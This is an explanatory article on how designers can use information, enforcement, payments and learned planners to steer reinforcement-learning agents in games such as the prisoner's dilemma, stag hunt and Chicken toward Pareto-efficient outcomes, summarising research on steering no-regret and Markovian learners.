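# Designing environments in which AI agents reach Pareto-efficient outcomes

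## What Pareto efficiency means and why learning agents miss it

An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Economists apply this idea, named after Vilfredo Pareto, to markets, treaties and shared resources. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI agents, programs that act on their own to pursue a goal, increasingly meet agents that work for someone else. When each agent learns to do well for itself, the group often settles on an outcome that is worse for every member than another they could have reached.

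The designer is whoever sets the rules, payoffs, information or partners that the agents encounter, such as a company that runs a marketplace or a laboratory that trains agents together. Designers can help agents reach Pareto-efficient outcomes, but which remedy works depends on why the agents fell short. The reasons are easiest to see in games small enough to work out by hand.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and the frontier

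A game specifies who the agents are, what each can do and what payoff each receives from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. For a learning agent, it is the reward the agent tries to increase. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

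| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One way to read the numbers is that each agent starts with 1, and an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 2.

We can work out what self-interested agents will do in this game by fixing one agent's action and comparing the other's payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) does this for a dilemma with slightly different payoffs. If the second agent cooperates, the first earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second agent defects, the first earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns the first agent 1 more in either case, and the same is true for the second agent. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no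 agent gains by changing its own strategy alone.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises both payoffs from 1 to 2. An outcome is Pareto-efficient (or Pareto-optimal) if no Pareto improvement on it is possible within a stated group of agents, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes. Mutual defection is not on the frontier, but the other three outcomes are, including the two in which one agent exploits the other. For example, any change from (3, 0) would help the second agent but leave the first with less than 3, so it would not be a Pareto improvement.

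An efficient outcome can therefore still be bad for one of the agents. The outcome (3, 0) is efficient, but it isn't an improvement on (1, 1) for both agents, because the second agent's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that is both efficient and a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium. It also has the highest social welfare, which is the sum of the agents' payoffs, at 4 compared with 3 for exploitation and 2 for mutual defection. Efficiency is also defined only within a stated group, so two sellers who keep prices high may be on their own Pareto frontier at their customers' expense.

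### Temptation, mistrust and deadlock

The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, a game in which each agent's self-interest leads to an outcome worse for all than mutual cooperation. An agent does better by defecting even when it is certain its partner will cooperate, so more trust between them would not help.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can miss the efficient outcome because they don't trust each other enough. If they hunt a stag together, they get 4 each. A hunter who hunts hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, since neither hunter gains by switching to hares if the other is sure to hunt the stag, and it is the only efficient outcome. But both hunting hares, for payoffs of (3, 3), is also an equilibrium. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability p expects 4p + (1 − p), or 1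 + 3p, from hunting it too, which exceeds 3 only when p is above two thirds. If both hunters are even slightly less confident than that, they will reasonably keep hunting hares, and each will see the other's choice as confirming their doubts.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when their aims do not conflict. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

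Chicken poses a different problem again. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **First driver swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Every outcome except the crash is efficient, and each of the three efficient outcomes has a social welfare of 6. Two of them are also equilibria, because if one driver dares, the other does best to swerve. Self-interest can therefore lead to the frontier here, which it cannot do in the prisoner's dilemma. But each driver prefers the equilibrium in which it dares, and if both dare, they crash. In a third equilibrium, each driver dares at random one time in six. They then crash once in 36 encounters and average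 about 2.67 each. Both would get 3 by always swerving, but that is not stable because either driver could then dare and get 5. Each driver may also refuse to sign a binding agreement because it expects to get its way without one.

Caution helps in this game. An agent that picks the action with the least bad worst case will swerve, and two such agents reach (3, 3). *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) includes a similar version of Chicken, in which pairs of cautious players do better than players in the randomising equilibrium. Caution is not a general solution, though, because the same rule leads both hunters to chase hares and both prisoners to defect.

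The terminology in this area is not quite settled. Hammond and colleagues reserve "miscoordination" for agents that have the same or nearly the same objective. They use "conflict" for any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose interests partly overlap, including both mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the crash in Chicken.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

Now suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma use reinforcement learning instead of reasoning about the game. Reinforcement learning is a kind of trial and error in which an agent does more of whatever has brought it reward. The agents play many times without remembering earlier rounds, and each treats the other as part of its surroundings. Researchers call such agents independent learners.

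Let the first agent cooperate with probability x and the second with probability y. Since cooperating costs 1 and a partner's cooperation brings 2, the first agent's average payoff is

1 − x + 2y.

The first agent earns more by lowering x, whatever y is, so learning pushes x down. It pushes y down for the same reason. Suppose both start at 0.5, where each agent earns 1.5. If only the first agent cuts its cooperation to 0.4, its payoff rises to 1.6. But the second agent learns to make the same cut, and with both at 0.4, each earns 1.4. Each has gained 0.1 from its own cut and lost 0.2 from the other's. Another cut of the same size would again gain each agent 0.1, so both keep cutting until neither cooperates and each earns 1.

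The first agent's update does not account for the harm to the second agent. An agent that tried to raise the sum of the two payoffs would instead update toward cooperation, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2, for a net gain of 1.

Each learner's environment also keeps changing. An agent earned 2 on average by defecting while its partner cooperated half the time, but by the end it earns 1 for the same action. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, call an environment stationary when the same action in the same situation brings the same reward at any time. Learning algorithms for single agents typically assume this, but the assumption fails when a second agent is learning too. Garrido-Merchán points out that the value each agent is trying to estimate then changes during estimation, and that its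 stored experience comes from a pattern of joint behaviour that no longer exists. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), independent learners may therefore never converge, though they sometimes perform acceptably in practice.

Defecting is better by exactly 1 at every value of y, so a learner would defect even with perfect and current information about its partner. The shifting environment therefore doesn't cause the defection, but it can decide the result in the stag hunt. Once one hunter goes for the stag less than two thirds of the time, the other learns to prefer hares, which gives the first even less reason to return to the stag. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) analyses learners of this type in a repeated stag hunt and finds that, below a threshold, the collapse of cooperation is irreversible.

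Noise also leads agents to hunt hare. Garrido-Merchán calculated exactly how often agents that revise their choices one at a time, with occasional mistakes, would reach each outcome of the stag hunt. With frequent mistakes, they spend 26% of the time on the joint stag hunt and 43% on the joint hare hunt. As mistakes become rare, the joint hare hunt's share rises to 99.995%. An agent hunting hare loses less when its partner makes a mistake, and neither more data nor a larger network would change that.

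Memory can make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) states that simple gradient learners, which change their strategy in whatever direction most increases their own payoff, always learn mutual defection. That holds for agents that cannot react to one another. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) gave their agents a memory of the partner's last move. Each agent then has two probabilities of cooperating, one after the partner cooperates and one after the partner defects. In the partner's strategy, the first probability minus the second is r. If the agent's long-run rate of cooperation rises slightly, the partner's rises by r times as much. At the payoffs above, each unit of extra cooperation directly lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises it by 2r through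 the partner's response, so cooperating more benefits the agent when r is greater than one half. A partner without memory has an r of zero, so the agent learns to defect, as in the earlier result.

The outcome then depends on how many reciprocators the learner meets. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that started with random strategies and each learned against the whole population at once, with the same ratio of cost to benefit as here. When every agent learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely around the same average, it ended close to "generous tit-for-tat", a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections, and payoffs were nearly as high as they could be. Both populations first became unforgiving, but in the mixed one the slow learners were still as willing to reciprocate as they had been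 at the start, so the others gained by cooperating with them. The result needs a large enough spread of learning rates, and it concerns agents that can compute exactly which way their payoff rises. It therefore shows that selfish learners can escape mutual defection, but gives less reason to expect that they will.

Q-learners can also be exceptions. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that such agents can learn to cooperate, though economists often regard the same behaviour as harmful collusion. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) examines Q-learners that remember one round. At any moment, each faces a fixed environment made up of the game and its opponent's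 current strategy.

Another approach is to make each agent anticipate how its behaviour will change what the other learns. Foerster and colleagues built such agents in 2018 and called them LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Ordinary agents kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, in which an agent starts by cooperating and defects only after its partner does. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this result surprised the researchers.

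Programs have faced this dilemma since Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of 1980, a history that *CoopEval* (2026) traces through the learning algorithms of the 1990s to present-day language models. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) replaced the single choice between "cooperate" and "defect" with sequential social dilemmas, in which an agent has to learn a whole course of action that amounts to one or the other. In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other for a while but earns nothing directly. The agents left each other alone when apples were plentiful and learned to fire as apples grew scarce. Agents with larger neural networks fired more at every level of scarcity. In a second game, Wolfpack, where hunting successfully requires close coordination, the larger networks cooperated more. Greater capability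 made the agents better at whatever each game rewarded, including aggression in Gathering.

### Dividing the gains

Pareto efficiency doesn't determine which point on the frontier agents should reach. Suppose two agents can agree on payoffs of (10, 2) or (5, 5), and receive (0, 0), called the disagreement point, if they fail to agree. Both agreements are efficient, since switching from either to the other makes one agent worse off. The first has higher social welfare, measured as the sum of the payoffs (12 against 10). The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point, is the second, since 5 × 5 = 25 and 10 × 2 = 20.

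John Nash derived the product from a short list of conditions. As Garrido-Merchán sets them out, the solution must be efficient, treat agents in identical positions alike, stay the same when an agent's payoffs are expressed in other units, and not depend on options that nobody would have chosen. The sum fails the condition about units. If the second agent's payoffs are recorded in units half the size, its numbers double and the options become (10, 4) and (5, 10). The second option now has the higher sum, 15 to 14, although nothing real has changed. The products are 40 and 50, in the same order as before. Adding payoffs makes sense for two firms that both count in dollars, but it is much less clear what the total would measure for two people whose assistants are negotiating over how they spend a weekend.

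The product is sensitive to the disagreement point. If the first agent could get 4 without a deal, its gains would be 6 from the first option and 1 from the second. The products would then be 12 and 5, so the lopsided option would win. An agent with a strong fallback therefore does well under this rule, even if it doesn't deserve to.

Which outcomes are efficient also depends on what the agents can do. If they can pay each other, they can choose (10, 2) and have the first agent give the second 4, leaving them with (6, 6). Both prefer that to (5, 5), which is then no longer on the frontier. Lotteries, which Nash's theory allows, expand the options less than payments do. If the agents agree to pick (5, 5) with probability two thirds and (10, 2) otherwise, their average payoffs are about 6.7 and 4. The product of these averages is higher than the product of the payoffs in either option alone.

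### What a designer can change

Public and private funders are interested in these questions for safety reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants alignment methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable and more strategic. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes the aim as finding "incentives and mechanisms to direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria". Hammond and colleagues argue that making each agent faithful to its own user is not enough, because users' interests may diverge and their agents will then face the same dilemma. They cite a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published Hammond's report, announced a $10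 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA.

A mechanism is a rule or institution that a designer adds to a game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure* describes mechanism design as engineering mechanisms that lead strategic agents to desirable outcomes. Tewolde observes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that designers need to know which of the possible choices will support such outcomes. Broadly, designers can work on five things.

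In Chicken, shared information can coordinate the drivers without any change to the game's payoffs. A coin toss that both can see is enough. If it lands heads, the first driver dares and the second swerves, and if it lands tails, they switch roles. When both follow this rule, they never crash and each averages a payoff of 3, and neither can gain by breaking it alone. A signal of this kind can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better for an agent whatever it knows about its partner's move.

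A designer can change the available actions by letting agents hand their decision to a third party or by removing a harmful option. Adding options does not always help. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a new, free link in a road network raises everyone's travel cost by a third once drivers have adapted to it, while the best achievable cost stays the same.

The designer may decide whom an agent trains with and whether the two will meet again. Because of the threshold in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, the same agent learns to cooperate among strong reciprocators but not among unconditional defectors.

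**Enforcement.** A promise to cooperate has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma as long as breaking it raises an agent's payoff by 1. If breaking it always incurs a penalty of more than 1, two agents that have made the promise will both cooperate.

A designer can change the agents' payoffs. In a standard example that Garrido-Merchán works through, selfish drivers all take the same one of two roads, and their average travel time is 1. A toll equal to the delay each driver causes the others moves half of them to the other road and reduces the average to 0.75. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer could reward each agent with the sum of both payoffs. Cooperating would then earn each agent 1 more than defecting, whatever the partner does.

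Engineers often add small bonuses to rewards to speed up training. A common type, which depends only on the state of the environment, leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, so agents trained with it may reach mutual defection sooner. To make cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot dilemma, a designer has to change the payoff for defecting relative to cooperating. Garrido-Merchán advises reporting such a change openly as a new game, since the agents have not solved the old one.

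## Payments that steer learning agents

A toll or a shared reward changes a game for as long as it stays in force. A temporary payment can be enough when the outcome the designer wants is already an equilibrium and the agents have merely settled on a worse one. Take two agents in the stag hunt that have both learned to hunt hares. The designer promises 2.1 to any agent that hunts the stag while its partner hunts hares, and nothing otherwise. Each agent's payoffs are now:

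| | Partner hunts the stag | Partner hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts the stag** | 4 | 1 + 2.1 = 3.1 |
| **Agent hunts hares** | 3 | 3 |

The promised payment makes hunting the stag better whatever the partner does, so both agents learn to do it. Once they do, neither qualifies for the payment and the designer spends nothing. The agents have no reason to go back to hunting hares even if the designer withdraws the promise.

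Getting agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma costs more. The designer has to pay each agent more than 1, the gain from defecting, every round it cooperates. At 1.1 per agent, a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation cost 2,200. If the designer stops paying, the agents learn to defect again. An outside payer would need its own reason to want cooperation, since it spends 2.2 a round to raise the agents' combined payoff from the game by 2.

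### Regret and the steering problem

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, worked out how far the cheap kind of steering extends. They assume almost nothing about how the agents learn, except that their regret grows slowly. An agent's regret after T rounds compares what it earned with what its best fixed strategy would have earned:

regret(T) = (payoff from the best fixed strategy over T rounds) − (payoff the agent received).

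The comparison holds the other agents' play fixed and includes the designer's payments. A no-regret learner's average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Standard algorithms keep total regret to roughly √T, so after 10,000 rounds it would be about 100, or 0.01 per round.

In the steering problem, the agents play the same game T times. Before each round, the designer sets how much it will pay each agent for each combination of actions. It cannot charge the agents. The target is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Steering succeeds if, as T grows, the average payment per round approaches zero and the agents produce the target outcome in almost every round. Only payments made count towards this average, so the designer can keep promising large sums for combinations of actions that no longer occur. The target must be an equilibrium because, as Monderer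 and Tennenholtz observed in 2004, a designer who can only add payments cannot secure any other outcome for free.

The payment rule is simple when the agents each move once, at the same time. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1. An agent that plays its part in the target receives a small bonus, α, plus 1 if any other agent does not play its part. An agent that does not play its part receives no payment.

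These payments make playing its part the best choice for each agent in every round. If the others play their parts, the agent's part was already a best response, and the bonus puts it ahead by at least α. If someone deviates, the agent could lose at most 1 by playing its part. The further payment covers that loss, and the bonus again puts the agent's part ahead. The stag hunt needs no bonus at the target because hunting the stag together already beats hunting hares by 1, but in other games an equilibrium action may only tie with another, and the bonus breaks the tie.

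An agent that strays in a share δ of the rounds therefore has an average regret of at least αδ per round, so if its average regret is small, δ must be small too. A large bonus α is costly when every agent is on target, but a tiny one gives agents little reason to stay there. Each time an agent strays, the designer must make the larger payment to the others.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem balances the two costs. With n agents whose regret is at most R(T), let

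ε = 4nR(T)/T and α = √ε.

Once T is large enough for α to be at most 1, the average payment to each agent and the distance from the target are both at most 2√ε. The distance is twice the share of rounds that miss the target. For two agents with a regret of √T, the bound is about 0.18 after a million rounds, so the agents miss the target at most 9% of the time. After 100 million rounds, the bound is about 0.06. The guaranteed convergence is slow, though Zhang and colleagues did not try to find the best constants.

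### Why a fixed budget fails

The average payment can shrink while the total keeps growing. The same bound allows the total paid to each agent to reach about 179,000 after a million rounds and 5.7 million after 100 million. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total is enough to steer every group of no-regret learners, so some growth is unavoidable.

The stag hunt shows why. Suppose the designer has 21 to spend. One agent hunts the stag for ten rounds while its partner stays on hares. The designer pays it 2.1 each time, which exhausts the budget. The designer can no longer afford to keep its promise of payment, the agent goes back to hares, and both stay there. Over a long run, the best fixed strategy in hindsight is to hunt hares, which earns 3 a round. The partner has earned exactly that and the first agent slightly more, so neither has any regret, yet they are still in the worse equilibrium.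 An agent could drain the budget this way deliberately or just by experimenting.

### Games with several moves

In a card game or a negotiation, a strategy specifies what an agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise. If the designer can inspect complete strategies, steering works about as well as before. The designer pays each agent as though all the others had followed the target, adds a small bonus for following it, and tops up the total so that it is never negative. Average payments still shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4).

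A designer that sees only the moves the agents make has a harder task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, n agents choose between stag and hare without knowing which of two situations they are in. Usually, a single agent picked by chance chooses alone and gets ½ for the hare and nothing for the stag. With probability 1/(n + 1), the agents instead choose in turn, and each gets 1 if all of them pick the stag. The best equilibrium is for everyone to pick the stag, but everyone picking the hare is also an equilibrium.

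Suppose the agents have settled on the hare. If the designer pays them for choosing the stag when alone, it will have to keep paying after they have all switched to the stag, because agents will still find themselves alone. The designer can avoid this by paying an agent only when it starts a group hunt and the next agent doesn't join. An agent is n times as likely to be choosing alone as to be starting a group hunt, so this payment has to exceed n/2 to outweigh the payoff from the hare. A game of this type with enough agents will therefore require a payment above any cap the designer sets.

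Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise slowly with the number of rounds T, in proportion to T^(1/8). The bound on average payments then falls only as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds instead of 16. These are worst-case results, and in most of the games Zhang and colleagues simulated, a fixed cap of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard no-regret algorithm exactly to the target.

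### Correlated equilibrium as a target

Some desirable outcomes require the agents to randomise together. In a correlated equilibrium, a random draw gives each agent a recommendation, and each does best to follow its own if the others follow theirs. The coin toss that settles who dares in Chicken is an example. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but the coin toss is not a Nash equilibrium, because agents in a Nash equilibrium choose independently.

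Payments alone cannot steer agents to every equilibrium in which they randomise. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each get 1 for matching and −1 for failing to match, and the designer wants them to randomise. The agents can always settle on a match instead, unless the designer keeps paying them not to.

The designer can get around this by giving advice as well as payments. This creates a larger game in which following the advice is itself an action. Everyone following it is a Nash equilibrium without randomising, so the earlier payment rules apply. In Chicken, the designer could toss a coin to decide which driver to tell to dare and which to swerve. It promises 10.1 to a driver that dares as advised and crashes because the other ignored its advice, and 2.1 to a driver that swerves as advised when the other also swerves. Following the advice is then best whatever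 the other driver does, and the designer pays nothing when both follow it.

Another reason to target correlated equilibria is that agents using a simple regret-minimising rule approach the set of them without any advice, as Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000. The agents' shared history can serve as the coin. But the set may be large and contain poor outcomes, such as both hunters chasing hares. Steering lets the designer choose among the equilibria in the set. The designer doesn't need to know at the start which one it wants, because Zhang and colleagues give a method that searches for the best equilibrium while steering towards it, although this method converges more slowly, at a rate proportional to T^(−1/6).

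### When the learning rule is unknown

Low regret is a mild assumption, but some learners violate it. People rely heavily on recent experience, and several popular training methods adjust an agent's current strategy without tracking everything that came before. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) studies agents of this kind. Here, an agent is Markovian if its next strategy depends only on its current strategy and the rewards it faces, including the designer's payments.

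The designer doesn't know the exact learning rule. It has a finite list of candidates, called the model class, and can simulate each of them as often as it likes, but it gets only one run of T steps with the real agents and cannot reset them. Its payments should therefore depend on the whole history of the run, because the way the agents have reacted so far is evidence about which rule they follow. Huang and colleagues look for the history-dependent strategy that maximises, on average over the candidates,

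β × (quality of the agents' final behaviour) − (total payments),

where β sets how much the designer cares about the result compared with the cost. They prove that the best strategy under this formula is Pareto-efficient in a special sense: no other strategy gives a lower cost or a better result under one candidate rule without doing worse somewhere else. This concerns the designer's aims and says nothing about the agents' payoffs.

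They also prove that, for one common family of learning rules, some sequence of payments can bring the agents as close to the designer's goal as the designer likes. This holds from any starting point at which every action has some chance of being chosen, provided that the run is long enough and the cap on payments is high enough.

The test game was a stag hunt in which hunting together pays each agent 5. The agents learned at average rates of 0.7 (slow) or 1.0 (fast), and the designer had 500 steps. The table shows how often each strategy brought the agents within 0.01 of the best total payoff, and what it cost.

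| Strategy | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| Infers the speed from the history | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

A designer would usually fail if it wrongly assumed that the agents learned quickly, and would overpay by nearly half if it wrongly assumed that they learned slowly. The strategy that inferred the agents' learning speed avoided most of the failures and most of the overpayment.

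A harder test involved ten "avaricious" agents, some of which learned more slowly when payments were high and so could collect them for longer. Each agent could be one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. Small payments could not reveal which agents were greedy, because all the types behave alike when payments are below a threshold. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a strategy whose only task in the opening steps was to identify the agents' types. It did so almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. The final result was close to what a designer could achieve by knowing the types from the start.

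In another experiment, neural networks played a stag hunt on a grid. The designer steered them to the stag while seeing only their recent movements.

Huang and colleagues judge success by how the agents behave at the end of the run, and the target behaviour need not be an equilibrium. This makes their method more flexible than Zhang and colleagues' but also weaker. For example, it could get agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by the last step, but they would start drifting back to defection as soon as the payments ended. The designer's list of candidate learning rules must also include the true one, or something close to it.

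### Planners that learn what to pay

A planner is a designer that is itself a learning program. It can be trained by reinforcement learning to increase social welfare, but this is difficult because its payments affect welfare only after the agents have learned from them. The planner's payments for a round don't change the agents' payoffs from the game in that round.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, solved this by having the planner calculate how its payments will change the agents' next learning step. The idea is close to opponent shaping, except that the planner is not a player and aims at the welfare of the whole group. It adjusts its payment rule in the direction

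Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV.

Here V is social welfare without the payments, Vᵢᵖ is what agent i expects to receive from the planner, and ηᵢ is the agent's learning rate. ∇ᵢ is the slope with respect to the agent's strategy, and ∇ₚ the slope with respect to the payment rule. The part in brackets measures how a change in the payment rule would alter the agent's next step, and the last factor measures how much that step would add to welfare.

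The two agents in the prisoner's dilemma again cooperate with probabilities x and y, so the first earns 1 − x + 2y and welfare is 2 + x + y. If the planner pays b for cooperating, the first agent's payoff changes by b − 1 for each unit of x, so at a learning rate of η its next step changes x by η(b − 1). Raising b by 0.1 adds 0.1η to that step and the same amount to welfare. A planner following the formula therefore raises b even while b is below 1 and the agents are still learning to defect. A planner that tracked only observed welfare would see it fall until b passed 1.

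Baumann and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 4,000 rounds, starting from a 25% chance of cooperating, with a planner that could add or take away up to 3 per round. They then switched the planner off and ran another 4,000 rounds. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | Without a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
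| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation survived where it was an equilibrium. In Chicken, where cooperating means swerving, it is not one, and the results varied widely between runs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, payments by Baumann and colleagues' planner fell almost to zero while it was on, because it could punish as well as reward. The cost of more than 1 per agent per round applies to a designer that can only give. The planner began by rewarding cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once defection had become rare and punishing it was cheaper. A fine of more than 1 deters an agent from defecting without anyone having to pay it, but the planner has to remain in place to impose it.

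When the planner could only move payoffs from one agent to the other, cooperation still reached 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 98.9% in Chicken. In the stag hunt it averaged 69.2% and varied widely between runs, probably because redistribution cannot make hunting hares together less attractive to both agents at once. A greater weakness is that the planner needs precise information. When Baumann and colleagues replaced the exact slopes with estimates from observed play, cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, and the planner paid out several times as much. Agents can also arrange transfers among themselves by contract.

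*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to neural networks in longer games. Its planner lets the agents update, observes how they then behave, and works backwards through the update to find how a different payment would have changed the result. In the paper's Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that does so loses 1. When two of five agents must pull levers, the planner can achieve at most about 26: three exits worth 30, minus 2 for the levers and slightly more than 2 in payments to the agents that pull them. The planner reached this result, while one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs.

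Yang and colleagues also tried Cleanup, in which agents earn rewards by collecting apples, but the apples stop growing unless someone clears away waste. The planner learned to pay one agent to clean while the other collected. Yang and colleagues did not report switching the planner off in either game. In Escape Room, at least, the payments would probably have to continue, because an agent that pulls a lever unpaid loses 1 each time and gets nothing in return.

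Both of these planners follow the agents' learning one step at a time. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) instead predicts the equilibrium where the learning is supposed to end. It starts with a neural network that already predicts an equilibrium for any game it receives. A second network proposes changes to a game's payoffs, the first predicts what the agents will then do, and the second learns from how well that behavior suits the designer.

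This requires an equilibrium that changes smoothly as the payoffs change. Nash equilibria are unsuitable because a game may have several, and a small change in payoffs can make one disappear. Approximate correlated equilibria form a connected set, and Thoma and colleagues pick its most random member, which is always unique. For each task, they trained one proposing network for all games with 2 to 16 actions per player, so it can handle a new game without retraining.

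The predictions overstated how well the contracts worked. In one task, the proposing network writes contracts for a principal, who hires agents but sees only the result of their work. In one example, the principal is a father who comes home to find the Christmas tree standing, missing or burnt down, and cannot tell which of his two children helped. With correlated equilibrium as the solution, the contracts appeared to raise the principal's payoff by 0.25 on average and to do no harm in 79% of cases. When an exact solver replaced the predicting network, the gain fell to 0.05 and the share to 52%. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the proposing network had learned to exploit the predicting network's errors. The gain fell less, from 0.33 to 0.20, with a looser type of equilibrium in which an agent must decide whether to follow its recommendation before seeing it.

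### What the designer has to know

Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both assume that the designer knows every payoff in the game. A modest error in these payoffs can make the steering fail. Suppose the designer of the stag hunt believes that an agent that hunts stag alone gets 1.5, when it really gets 1. A promised payment of 1.6 would then seem sufficient, since 1.5 + 1.6 = 3.1, which is more than the 3 from hunting hares. But the agent would actually get only 2.6, so both agents could keep hunting hares.

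A designer that does not know the agents' preferences can try to make the agents reveal them. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) presents a mechanism in which each agent reports everyone's preferences. The designer carries out what a report calls for unless another agent describes its own preferences differently. The agent that disagrees then receives an alternative it would prefer only if the report was false, and the agent that made the report pays a fine larger than anything it could gain from lying. In equilibrium, all reports lead to the intended outcome, no agent disagrees with another's report, and no one pays anything.

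Every correlated equilibrium of this mechanism gives the intended outcome, so agents that only minimise regret will reach it. The designer's rule must satisfy Maskin monotonicity. If the rule picks different outcomes in two situations, some agent must be willing to swap the first outcome for an alternative in the second situation but not in the first. Otherwise no one would have a reason to expose a false report. The theory also assumes that the agents know each other's preferences, but Banerjee and colleagues found that agents using a simple regret rule succeeded without that knowledge in a simulated sale between a buyer and a seller.

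All of these methods also assume that an agent values a payment as much as an equal payoff from the game. The designer can guarantee this when writing the agents' reward function, but it may not hold for agents that other companies have trained. For example, a delivery agent rewarded only for speed would ignore any offer of money. Fines also require the designer to have the power to collect them from agents that might prefer to leave.

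### Who sets the goal

Steering theorems hold for any equilibrium the designer picks, good or bad. In the stag hunt, a designer could promise 1.1 to any agent that hunts hares while its partner hunts the stag. That agent would get 4.1 instead of 4, so hunting hares would be best whatever the partner did. The agents would end up at (3, 3), and the payments would stop. Leading them to the stag would take a promise of 2.1, so here the designer can make the agents worse off with a smaller promise. In Zhang and colleagues' matching example, the designer wants the players' welfare to be as low as possible.

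A planner designed to improve social welfare may still pursue the wrong goal. Yang and colleagues gave theirs control over taxes in a simulated economy and measured social welfare as total output multiplied by an index of equality. In a version where the agents had first learned to work without taxes, the planner soon learned to raise this score by taxing skilled agents heavily and levelling incomes. The score peaked around episode 1,300. The agents then had little reason to work, and output fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. Output recovered after the planner adjusted its taxes, but people in a real economy would have had to live through the slump.

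The contracts in Thoma and colleagues' experiment serve the principal's profit, an objective that doesn't prevent the agents from ending up worse off. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard against this. In its version of Cleanup, five agents harvest apples, and the principal can recruit up to five cleaners and pay them from a tax on the harvest. A contract is acceptable only if every harvester does at least as well as it would without one and every cleaner earns at least zero. Any Pareto improvement must meet the condition for harvesters.

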